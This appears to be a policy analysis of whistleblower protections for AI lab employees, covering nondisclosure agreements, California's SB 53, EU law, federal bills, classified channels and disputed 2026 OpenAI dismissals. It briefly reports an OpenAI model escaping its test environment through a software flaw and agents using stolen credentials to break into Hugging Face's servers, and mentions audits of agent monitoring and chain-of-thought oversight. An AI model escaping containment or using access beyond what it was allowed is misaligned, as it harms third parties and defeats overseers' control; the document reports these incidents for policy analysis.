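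He got that outcome through publicity rather than through a court. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that the law offered him little protection. In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), the National Labor Relations Board had ruled that an employer may not even offer severance agreements with such broad bans on criticism, but that ruling doesn't cover managers and supervisors.

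In June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the Right to Warn letter. They asked AI companies not to enforce agreements that barred criticism about risks, and not to punish staff who revealed confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. They accepted that trade secrets needed protection.

In an August letter, Grassley (2024) asked Altman whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms, and requested copies of the new agreements. Altman replied publicly that in May the company had cancelled the non-disparagement terms and its power to take back vested equity.

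### What the labs' agreements permit now

OpenAI still bars former staff from revealing trade secrets, and cited the technology's importance for US national security as a reason when it published its Raising Concerns Policy in January (OpenAI, 2026). Under the policy, staff may report concerns to outside authorities without asking first. But OpenAI lists "media leaks" in the policy as an example of misconduct and expects staff to report misconduct by others. An engineer who tells a journalist about a failed safety test could therefore face an investigation after a colleague reports her. The limits of confidentiality became the subject of a public dispute in October 2026, when the company dismissed three safety researchers.

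The policy is more permissive for staff in the European Union because EU law requires it. They may have legal protection for going to the press if they have already reported the problem and nobody took proper action in time. They may also be protected if they reasonably believe that there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public, or that the authorities would expose them to retaliation or let someone destroy evidence. An engineer in Dublin could therefore have a legal defence for giving an interview that would get her colleague in San Francisco fired.

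Anthropic also used non-disparagement agreements in some earlier severance deals. Its cofounder Sam McCandlish wrote in July 2024 that the company had never tied them to vested equity, that anyone who had signed one was free to say so, and that Anthropic wouldn't enforce them against people raising safety concerns. He added that it would still honour its own obligations under mutual agreements. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns to reduce AI risks, credits Anthropic with publicly renouncing such clauses in severance agreements. A former employee can therefore call the company reckless, but its nondisclosure agreements can still stop her from supporting that claim with unpublished evidence.

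Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI don't appear to have published their standard agreements. The Future of Life Institute compared eight AI companies' whistleblowing policies and checked whether each explicitly states that nondisclosure and non-disparagement agreements can't block reports about safety. Three companies scored 7 or 10, and the other five scored zero. A company may have scored zero because its policy is unpublished rather than harsh, but its staff still can't safely assume that they may speak.

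### A nondisclosure agreement for federal workers

Secrecy duties can spread well beyond the work that first justified them. In May 2026 the US government's personnel agency, OPM, proposed a standard nondisclosure agreement for civil servants, including the great majority who never handle intelligence. OPM's *Confidential Government Information Nondisclosure Agreement* (2026) covers any non-public, confidential or proprietary information that employees may not legally disclose. Its examples include internal operations, personnel matters, procurement and documents that officials write before making a decision.

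OPM's examples of harm include advance leaks of a military raid on Venezuela and the release of personal information about some 4,500 immigration-enforcement staff, either of which could have got people killed. They also include news stories about OPM's own draft rules on managing and dismissing employees. Scott Kupor, the agency's director, argued in an OPM announcement that private companies routinely ask staff who handle sensitive information to sign such agreements, and that the government shouldn't have a lower standard. The comparison overlooks voters' claim to know how their government works, which doesn't extend to a company's customer list.

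Each agency could decide whether to use the form. OPM says the form creates no new limits on speech and still allows reports that whistleblower law protects. Critics dispute this. Nextgov's *OPM proposes requiring all feds to sign an NDA* (2026) points out that employees would also have to tell their agency if they learned that a colleague had disclosed protected information. Protect Democracy (2026) argued in a joint letter with other groups that the definition was so vague that employees would keep quiet about lawful subjects, and that the form would in effect restrain speech in advance.

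Sources differ on how long the duty would last. Protect Democracy says five years after an employee leaves, while *Krishnamoorthi, Landsman Lead 44-Member Effort Opposing Trump Administration Proposal* (2026), from Rep. Raja Krishnamoorthi's office, calls the agreements indefinite.

Even if the form added no new duties, it could make existing ones much riskier to break. In July, OPM finalised rules that let it remove federal workers for violating or refusing to comply with a nondisclosure agreement, through a process that bypasses most of their appeal rights. In August, Representatives Eugene Vindman and Suhas Subramanyam introduced the Federal Worker Protection Act. Government Executive's *Bill would let federal whistleblowers sue if disciplined over violating NDAs* (2026) says the bill would require agencies to print employees' whistleblower rights beside every signature line and get each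 agreement approved by the Office of Special Counsel, which handles whistleblower complaints. Workers punished over a protected disclosure could sue the agency directly in federal court. Inspectors general would also have to certify the agreements, according to FedManager's *House Democrats Move to Block Federal Worker NDA Restrictions*.

OPM received about 30,000 comments on the plan. Wagner (2026) reported in mid-November, in *OPM's plan to make feds sign NDAs faces new challenge*, that Krishnamoorthi and Representative Greg Landsman had introduced another bill, which would bar the government from spending money to finish or carry out the plan.

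A promise to preserve whistleblower rights doesn't ensure that employees hear about them. In August, the NSA's inspector general found that the agency routinely failed to inform staff of those rights in its existing agreements (Wagner 2026, *Watchdog*). The NSA is one of the agencies that NSPM-11 directs to help AI companies protect their models. If it used its own forms at a lab, the lab's staff could get the same defective notices.

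### Six statements by a former employee

Suppose a journalist calls the engineer, who left her lab after signing a broad nondisclosure agreement and a non-disparagement agreement. The table shows which limits would probably apply to what she says. Her contracts could be narrower, and a court might refuse to enforce parts of them.

It is unclear whether trade-secret law protects the unpublished test result. The lab could argue that competitors would gain by learning what its model can do. The worker could answer that the lab benefits from keeping a bad result secret only because it is embarrassing. Her nondisclosure agreement would probably cover the result either way.

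| Statement | Trade-secret law | Nondisclosure agreement | Non-disparagement agreement | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The company is reckless." | No | No | Yes | No |
| "I signed a promise not to criticise the company." | No | Only if the promise is itself confidential | Possibly | No |
| "At a staff meeting, a director told us to finish safety testing in a week." | Probably not | Yes | Probably | No |
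| "This unpublished change to the training method halved our costs." | Yes | Yes | No | Only if the government controls the work |
| "An intelligence agency uses the model to choose targets," learned on a classified project | Possibly | Yes | Possibly | Yes |
| "The unreleased model failed our test for helping people make biological weapons." | Possibly | Yes | Probably | Only if the government controls the test or its result |

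## Can staff report dangers that are secret but not illegal?

An engineer who can't safely tell a journalist that a model failed a biological-weapons safety test may still want to tell a regulator. In the United States, the law usually protects her only if she is reporting lawbreaking, and a lab may break no law by building a model that helps a beginner grow a pathogen.

California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, is typical. It protects an employee who gives a government agency or a manager information that she reasonably believes reveals a breach of a statute or regulation. She can be mistaken, but she must believe the information reveals a breach. New York's law is an exception because it also protects private employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

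Congress has mostly protected private-sector whistleblowers one industry at a time, often after a disaster. Sayidali and colleagues point to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which followed the collapse of Enron, and the Dodd-Frank Act, which followed the 2008 financial crisis. Nuclear and airline workers have their own laws, but AI workers don't. During a recent cybersecurity evaluation, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Sayidali and colleagues think it is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and warned the government.

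### The Right to Warn letter

The Right to Warn letter, published on 4 June 2024, addressed this gap. Eleven of its thirteen signatories worked or had worked at OpenAI, and the other two at Google DeepMind. The four still at OpenAI all signed anonymously. The letter argued that labs know much more about their models' abilities and weaknesses than they have to tell governments, so current and former staff are among the few people who can hold the labs to account. Laws against retaliation for reporting illegal acts don't help when the risk isn't yet regulated.

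The signatories asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. A company won't make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or take away vested benefits because of such criticism.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with an independent expert organisation.
3. It will support open criticism, and let staff raise concerns about risks in public as long as they protect trade secrets.
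4. It won't retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth principle caused most of the disagreement. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, replied publicly that releasing a lab's confidential information can be dangerous, however good the motive. He said the letter would in effect let safety staff disclose whatever they judged necessary, and predicted that product teams would stop inviting safety researchers to sensitive meetings if they expected the researchers to go public later. OpenAI said its staff already had an anonymous hotline.

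Both of Achiam's points have some merit. The full record of a biological-weapons test could include the questions that got the model to help. Trust matters too, because a safety researcher who hears about a project only after launch can't do much about it. But the signatories claimed the freedom to go public only while there was no adequate anonymous process for raising concerns. They accepted that once one existed, staff should use it first. Achiam's objections are also much weaker against confidential reports to a regulator, who can read the test record without publishing it. Lawmakers have since mostly chosen confidential reporting.

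### What California's SB 53 protects

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, is now the law that comes closest to the letter's demands. It followed a report that Governor Newsom had requested, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which named whistleblower protection as one of the main ways to make AI development more transparent.

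SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power. Its whistleblower section protects only a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). A researcher who tests models for weapons knowledge clearly qualifies, but a data-centre engineer who comes across her results probably doesn't. Earlier versions of the bill also covered contractors and unpaid advisers, but the Legislature removed those groups.

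One of the two kinds of problem a covered employee can report is a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if no law has been broken. The risk must be that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident, so a chatbot that harmed thousands of users one at a time wouldn't qualify. The model must also do one of a few listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

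The other kind of problem is a breach of SB 53 itself. SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it. A lab that conceals a dangerous test result may therefore break the law, even if the danger itself is legal. Any employee could then report the violation under section 1102.5, including the data-centre engineer whom SB 53's whistleblower section doesn't cover. Sayidali and colleagues criticise the law's catastrophic threshold but don't mention this route, which could matter more in practice.

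Under SB 53, a covered employee who has reasonable cause to believe what she reports may go to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over her, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The lab can't use a nondisclosure agreement to stop her. SB 53 doesn't protect her if she goes to a journalist or an outside evaluator (an independent organisation that tests a lab's models).

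If the lab punishes the employee for her report, she can sue. Once she shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the lab must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. This helps her because labs seldom write down that they are retaliating. A court can order the lab to stop, and she can recover her legal fees if she wins, according to CalMatters' copy of the official digest.

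Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also run an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns. According to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), they must send monthly updates to the person who reported a concern and quarterly summaries to directors and officers. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (2025), Luskin welcomed the channel and the duty to post notices of workers' rights but thought the protections as a whole fell short.

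### European protections

EU law also ties whistleblower protection to breaches, but more of the dangerous things a lab might do count as breaches. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. An employee who finds that her lab ignored a severe risk can therefore often point to a duty the lab neglected.

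From 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive to reports of breaches of the act. That date appears not to have changed. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying parts of the act, but the delay concerned high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and did not affect Article 87. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, opened an anonymous reporting channel that same month, so for most of a year staff could report breaches without being sure of protection.

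The directive is broader than SB 53 in several ways. It covers contractors, job applicants and former staff, whatever their duties. It also treats conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules as a breach, even if the conduct is technically lawful. A person who had reasonable grounds to believe her information was true can go to her employer or straight to the authorities, and under some conditions to the press. A nondisclosure agreement doesn't make her liable for a report the directive protects, and if her employer harms her after she reports, it must prove it had other reasons.

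Some countries protect reports of danger even when no one has broken a rule. In Ireland, where several labs have offices, an employee may report that someone's health or safety is likely to be endangered. Britain has had a similar rule since 1998, and it covers Google DeepMind's staff in London.

National security is the main exception. The AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, and the directive leaves national rules on classified information in place.

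### Federal bills and the risk of pre-emption

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would give AI workers across the United States a similar right. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it on 15 May 2025 with three Democrats and two other Republicans, according to U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). The bill was still in the Senate's health, education and labour committee in June 2026, according to Legisletter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office, reports that 22 groups have written to the committee's chairman in support.

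The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect reports of failures to respond to substantial dangers to public safety, public health or national security, as well as reports of violations of law, according to the Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). It would separately protect reports of security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI technology. That protection would have suited the OpenAI employees who, according to Reuters, warned for years about weak security. A worker who faced retaliation could complain to the Labor Department, and could go to federal court if the department didn't decide within 180 days. She could win her job back and twice her lost pay.

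The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the law that protects federal employees, so courts have already interpreted it. The best-known case is that of Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police, who lost her job after telling *The Washington Post* in 2003 that staff shortages were putting the public at risk. A federal appeals court told the board hearing her case to consider how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. She got her job back in 2011.

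A test showing that a finished model helps beginners make a pathogen would be strong evidence on all three questions. A researcher who believed the lab's methods would produce an uncontrollable system in five years would have a weak case on likelihood and timing, even if she turned out to be right. The bill would therefore close much of the gap for dangers a lab has measured, but less for the long-term dangers that worried many of the letter's signatories.

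In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. That version also covers contractors. Sayidali and colleagues thought the amendment gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. The original bill will lapse on 3 January 2027, when the next Congress begins, unless Congress passes it first.

The Great American AI Act has its own whistleblower protections, but it was still a discussion draft in June 2026. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that industry, civil-society and labour groups all opposed it. Sayidali and her co-authors regard the Act as an advance "to an extent" but clearly prefer Grassley's bill.

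New federal law could also leave some workers worse off if it overrode state law before an equivalent federal protection was ready. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed that Congress copy the main features of state laws such as SB 53 and then replace those laws with federal law. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the plan's whistleblower terms depend on the phrase "severe risk", which OpenAI doesn't define. SB 53's threshold is high, but a researcher can read it before deciding whether to report. Under an undefined standard, she would not learn what counted as severe until a court ruled on her dismissal.

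In December 2025 President Trump also ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a California statute, so SB 53's protections stand unless Congress or a court removes them.

### Rules that override secrecy contracts

Some older federal rules protect a report regardless of what the employee has signed. In 2011, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 21F-17, which forbids impeding anyone from contacting the SEC about a possible breach of securities law. Enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement counts as impeding.

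The SEC can act before a company has silenced anyone. In 2015 it fined the engineering company KBR $130,000, though it had found no case in which KBR stopped someone from reporting. KBR had made witnesses in internal investigations sign a warning that they could lose their jobs if they discussed the matter without permission. The SEC can also fine privately held companies. In 2023 it fined one, the energy company Monolith Resources, $225,000 over exit agreements that made staff give up whistleblower rewards. In July 2024 whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's agreements, including its exit agreements, on similar grounds.

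This rule helps with an AI danger only if the danger also matters to investors. A lab that tells investors its model passed every safety test, when it failed an important one, may have committed fraud. Fraud is harder to argue if the lab tells investors nothing about the test. The Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) that Dodd-Frank protects an employee from retaliation only if she reported to the SEC itself before the company punished her.

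The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 contains a second override. Nobody can be held liable under federal or state trade-secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Employers are supposed to mention this immunity in their confidentiality agreements. If they don't, they can't recover punitive damages or legal fees from an employee who wasn't told about it.

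The immunity makes it much safer to show a document to a lawyer, but it is a defence against trade-secret claims and doesn't stop the lab from dismissing her. It also requires a suspected violation of the law, so it doesn't cover the lawful danger that her colleagues may fear most.

### When the danger is classified

Unlike most private employees, a person with access to classified information is protected when she reports a danger that breaks no law, but she can report it to far fewer people. The recipient generally needs a clearance and a need-to-know, and the person reporting must send the information over an approved system. If she shows it to a California prosecutor or an ordinary employment lawyer, she may commit a crime.

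President Obama issued the main executive rule, Presidential Policy Directive 19, in October 2012. It forbids retaliation against intelligence agency employees who make reports through approved channels, and bars officials from using a person's clearance to punish them for such a report. Protected reports include those about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. But the directive did not protect contractors' staff, such as Edward Snowden, from dismissal. Snowden was working for a contractor when he gave journalists NSA documents in 2013.

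Congress wrote much of the directive into law in 2014 and extended protection to employees of intelligence contractors in 2018. These employees may report to the inspector general (the internal watchdog) of the agency that hired their company, to certain senior officials and to the congressional intelligence committees.

Two laws give employees of other federal contractors stronger rights. Section 4701 of title 10 covers contractors for the Defense Department and NASA, and section 4712 of title 41 covers those for most other agencies. Both protect reports of gross mismanagement, waste, lawbreaking and substantial dangers to the public. An employee can report to any member of Congress, an inspector general, the official overseeing the contract or a manager at her company who is responsible for investigating such problems. If the agency denies her a remedy for retaliation or takes more than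 210 days to decide, she can sue in federal court.

Section 4701 might protect lab staff whose work has nothing to do with the Pentagon, because it covers employees of defence contractors and its clause on public danger doesn't require the danger to arise from the contract. A lab would argue that Congress intended to require that connection. When Representative Eric Burlison presented a bill to amend the law in July, he described the danger as "related to a contract or grant", according to the Congressional Record (2026). OpenAI could also point out that its $200 million Pentagon award in 2025 was a prototype agreement, not an ordinary procurement contract. Until a court accepts the literal reading, relying on it would be risky for an engineer.

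Neither law protects an employee if her report concerns an intelligence agency's activities or if she learned the information while working on a contract for one. She must use the weaker intelligence procedures, which don't let her sue in an ordinary court. An engineer fired for reporting a model flaw she found on an Army contract could therefore sue, while a colleague fired for reporting the same flaw from an NSA contract could not.

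### Losing a clearance for reporting

An official who wants to punish a cleared employee can suspend her clearance instead of dismissing her. If her job requires a clearance, the company will have to move her or let her go. Since *Department of the Navy v. Egan* largely keeps courts out of clearance decisions, she needs a procedure inside the government to challenge the suspension.

The 2014 law lets a worker who has lost her clearance ask the agency to review whether it acted in retaliation. She may later ask for a panel of three inspectors general to examine the case. If she wins, the agency can restore her clearance and pay her up to $300,000 in damages. But the panel only makes recommendations, and the agency's head decides whether to follow them.

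The early record was poor. In February 2018 Kevin Poulsen reported in *The Daily Beast* on an unpublished review of 190 retaliation complaints at six intelligence agencies. The agencies had found for the whistleblower in only one case, after 742 days. Some of the other 189 complaints probably had little merit, but it is hard to believe that all of them did.

Approved channels can also fail before anyone retaliates. In August 2019 an intelligence official complained to the intelligence community's inspector general about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. The inspector general found the complaint credible and urgent, so the acting Director of National Intelligence should have sent it to Congress within a week. He withheld it for several weeks on the Justice Department's advice, and Congress learned of it only because the inspector general revealed that it existed. In January 2025 Trump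 dismissed about 17 inspectors general. A judge later ruled that he had broken the law but didn't reinstate them. A lab employee deciding whether to use these channels has reason to ask who will read her report and how secure that person's job is.

These procedures also don't apply to access that a private lab controls. If a lab adopted the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* and withdrew an engineer's SenL-5 status after she reported a danger, she would have to challenge the withdrawal as ordinary retaliation under SB 53 or another employment law.

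### The contractor bill that reached the House floor

The Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2026 would remove some of these weaknesses. The Senate passed its version, S. 4631, by unanimous consent on 21 May. The text (congress.wiki, 2026) would delete the exclusion for intelligence work from both contractor laws and name contractors of intelligence agencies among the people they protect, so the NSA engineer could sue as well.

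The bill also protects:

- contractors' staff who refuse an order that would make them break a law related to the contract;
- former employees punished for reports they made before they left;
- the contracting companies themselves.

It bars federal officials from asking a company to retaliate, which would include calling a lab to suggest that it remove a troublesome researcher. If the agency head concluded after an inspector general's investigation that the lab had retaliated, the agency head could propose discipline for the official who had asked for it. No employment contract or arbitration clause could waive these rights.

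The House passed its own version, H.R. 5578, by voice vote on 20 July. It contains most of the same protections but keeps the exclusion for intelligence work. In the debate, Burlison cited a finding by the housing department's inspector general that weak protection had discouraged contractors from coming forward. The next day the Senate placed the House bill on its calendar, according to U.S. Congress' *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2026* (2026).

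On 30 November the House took up S. 4631 under a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds majority. Members of both parties spoke for it, and the chair declared it passed on a voice vote. Representative Glenn Grothman, who had brought the bill to the floor, then objected that too few members were present, which postponed the decision, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill* (2026). Members often make this objection to get a recorded vote, so it doesn't indicate that he opposed the bill.

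Newsroom America's *House Returns Tuesday to Take Up Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026) listed the postponed vote for 1 December and described the bill "as amended". If the House amends the bill, it must go back to the Senate before it can become law. If the amendment replaces the bill's text with the House's July text, the exclusion for intelligence work will remain, and the lab employees doing the most secret government work will gain least.

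### One withheld result in three workplaces

A researcher's tests might show that a new model gives beginners substantial help in making a dangerous pathogen. Her lab might then release the model and leave her result out of its published safety report.

At a private lab in San Francisco, her job makes her a covered employee under SB 53. The danger probably meets the catastrophic threshold, since a released pathogen could easily kill more than 50 people. She could also argue that the published report is misleading. She could use the internal channel or write to the attorney general and attach the test record. Because she would be reporting a suspected violation, she could also invoke the trade-secret immunity. The lab could still lawfully dismiss her if she sent the record to an outside evaluator that had no contract giving it access.

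An employee would be in a weaker position if the lab never released the model and published nothing about it. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes the storage and internal use of a model, so she could still report the danger. But the lab could argue that a model kept in its own data centre wasn't endangering anyone, and she might have no misleading statement from the lab to cite.

In Dublin she could report the lab to the EU's AI Office for failing to assess or reduce a systemic risk. She wouldn't have to prove the breach. Irish law would also protect her if she reported a likely danger to people's safety. If the authorities failed to act in time, she might be able to tell a journalist, although she would be wise to leave out anything that helped readers repeat the experiment.

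If she had run the test in a secure government facility under a classified contract with an intelligence agency, she couldn't take the result to the attorney general or the AI Office. She could go to the agency's inspector general or, by an approved route, to a congressional intelligence committee. Both could read the whole record, including the classified parts, while an outsider would have to take her word for it. But if they did nothing, she would have nowhere else to go, and the public would continue to use a model she knew was dangerous.

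| Whom she tells | Private lab in California | Office in Dublin | Classified intelligence contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| A manager or internal channel | Protected | Protected | Protected in some cases, if the recipient may see the information |
| A regulator or watchdog | Protected: attorney general or a federal authority | Protected: EU AI Office or an Irish authority | Protected: inspector general |
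| Legislators | Unclear, because SB 53 doesn't define "federal authority" | Usually only on the same conditions as the press | Protected: intelligence committees, by an approved route |
| A lawyer | Trade-secret immunity if she suspects a violation | Protected when she seeks legal advice | Only if the lawyer is approved to see the information |
| An outside evaluator | Not protected | Only on the same conditions as the press | Not protected; possibly a crime |
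| A journalist | Not protected | Protected under strict conditions | Not protected; possibly a crime |
| Remedy for retaliation | Lawsuit, with legal fees if she wins | Employment claim, with up to five years' pay for unfair dismissal | Review within the government |

### Do lab staff know and trust their channels?

These rights help only people who know about them, and there is little public evidence on whether staff do. A company could anonymously survey its staff in an afternoon on whether they know how to report a danger and whether they trust the people who would receive the report, but no frontier lab appears to have published such a survey.

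The Ethics & Compliance Initiative, an American non-profit, reported in 2021 that 79 per cent of US employees who had reported misconduct said they had suffered retaliation. That figure relies on their own accounts and covers everything from a cold manager to dismissal, so it doesn't show how often employers break the law. It does suggest that a researcher has reason to expect trouble after reporting a problem.

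Whether lab staff can report a danger that is secret but legal depends on their job title, their office and the contract they are working on, which makes the question harder for them than for most employees. A safety researcher and the engineer at the next desk may have to rely on different laws to report the same file. SB 53 requires labs to notify staff of their rights, but a posted notice won't tell the engineer whether she is a covered employee.

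Starting in 2027, California's attorney general must publish an annual anonymized summary of reports from covered employees. Few reports could mean that labs are safe, that their internal channels work, or that employees are afraid to use the law, so the state would learn more if it also surveyed lab staff.

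## What do the dismissals at OpenAI show?

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three of its safety staff: researchers Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, and programme manager Jasmine Wang. OpenAI accused them of mishandling sensitive information. They replied that they had lost their jobs for putting safety first and working with people outside the company. Neither side has published enough evidence for an outsider to tell who is right.

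### From the Hugging Face break-in to the dismissals

In July 2026, OpenAI agents used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers while looking for information they needed for a task, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate independently. Forlini reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) that Korbak and Balesni worked on OpenAI's own investigation and that Korbak was METR's technical contact at the company. METR published its findings in late August.

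METR had a second project at OpenAI that summer. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, tested OpenAI's system for monitoring AI agents inside the company, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026). An employee could have been allowed to discuss one project with METR but not the other.

On 1 September The Information published an article about Astra, a new OpenAI model. Astra's design reportedly improved performance but made its reasoning harder for people to see. In July 2025 the three had co-authored a paper arguing that developers can detect some risks by reading a model's chain of thought, the intermediate steps it writes down while working on a problem. They also warned that this method was imperfect and might be fragile.

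OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak and set out to find the source, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*. In September, OpenAI's security staff called the three researchers into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones, a request few employees in that position would feel free to refuse.

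The security staff found that some of the three had used disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside AI safety researcher. They suspected the three of passing him details of OpenAI's internal model designs. OpenAI considered Signal an unapproved channel, EconoTimes reported, but said its use was not the only reason for the dismissals.

These details became public only on 22 October. When *The Wall Street Journal* first reported the dismissals on 1 October, OpenAI said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026).

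The dismissals came about a week before the arrest of the Saudi engineer accused of bugging OpenAI's conference room, and OpenAI had begun investigating the three before its staff found the recorder. Free Press Journal also wrote, incorrectly, that the dismissals came weeks after the arrest.

### What each side says

On 8 October the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. They denied leaking concerns about Astra to The Information and denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR. They wrote that Balesni's job included working with other companies to keep AI models open to monitoring, and that he had taken care "to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them". They feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access.

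Each of them also gave an explanation on social media. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, orally and not in writing, that it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang wrote that OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, and the IT department hadn't acted on her request to remove it when she no longer needed it. Balesni believed that OpenAI had dismissed all three for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation".

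OpenAI replied the next day that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust. It also said it did not dismiss employees for raising concerns and that the investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the three had disclosed, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026). OpenAI praised their willingness to challenge ideas and said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors.

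The two accounts of Korbak's dismissal conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI might have dismissed him for sending METR a document it had told him to withhold, or for using a channel it had prohibited. In either case, OpenAI could truthfully say that it didn't object to him raising safety concerns, and he could truthfully say that he lost his job over his contact with METR. He and OpenAI may disagree mainly about how much authority his job gave him.

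OpenAI's public explanation stayed much the same from 1 to 9 October. That counts slightly in the company's favour, because employers who invent a reason for a dismissal sometimes change it later. But the explanation was so general that it could cover almost anything OpenAI later disclosed.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

OpenAI hasn't disclosed what the three shared, which policies they broke or what its investigators found. Those details and a few other records could make one account much more convincing than the other.

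| What is not public | What would support OpenAI | What would support the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| The material they shared | Details of unreleased models that the recipients had no permission to see | Redacted papers, or records METR needed for its investigation |
| The policy's wording | A clear ban on the channel or the disclosure, which staff had acknowledged | A vague rule, or one that let METR's contact use his own judgement |
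| The investigation's findings | Specific, serious breaches by each person | Mostly ordinary contact with safety organisations |
| Records of Wang's email access | Use of the account for something other than recruiting, or no request to remove her access | A dated request to IT, and no use outside recruiting |
| OpenAI's treatment of other staff | Dismissals of product staff for similar breaches | Product staff who did the same and kept their jobs |

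Some of this evidence may no longer exist. People who work on security often use disappearing messages for ordinary privacy. But if the chats with Greenblatt are gone, neither OpenAI nor the researchers can use them to show whether the conversations included a leak or were harmless.

OpenAI has a good reason to keep some of the remaining information private, because publishing the technical details it was trying to protect would spread them further. But it could publish the policy itself, such as rules about which messaging apps staff may use or who may approve a disclosure to an evaluator, without revealing anything about a model.

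### Leopold Aschenbrenner's security memo

OpenAI had a similar dispute with Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom it dismissed in April 2024 over the brainstorming document he had sent to outside researchers. In June 2024 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had written an internal memo the year before, warning that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its most important secrets. He said he shared the memo with some board members after a serious security incident, and OpenAI gave him a formal warning for doing so. When OpenAI dismissed him, he said, it told him the memo was why it was firing him rather than warning him again. OpenAI told *The New York Times* that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure.

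If Aschenbrenner is right, OpenAI dismissed him both for a possible breach of its confidentiality rules and for going to the board, and would have forgiven the breach alone. If OpenAI is right, it would have dismissed him for the leak even if he hadn't gone to the board. Both accounts fit the undisputed facts that he shared a document outside the company and had earlier complained about security.

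His case is easier to judge than the 2026 cases in one respect, because he has described the line that OpenAI called confidential. If his description is complete, the breach looks minor, because a planning date for human-level AI would help a competitor far less than a training method would.

The formal warning is more troubling, if it happened as he describes. A company's board is responsible for overseeing its managers, so an employee who thinks they are neglecting security has few better places to report it. Punishing him for telling the board would discourage the reports a lab needs to stop spies.

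### The safety executive dismissed in January 2026

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica. According to Sayidali and colleagues, she had also raised concerns about child safety and lost her job within weeks of objecting. OpenAI said she had sexually discriminated against a male colleague and that her departure was unrelated to the concerns she had raised. According to KFGO, an American radio station, she called the allegation "absolutely false".

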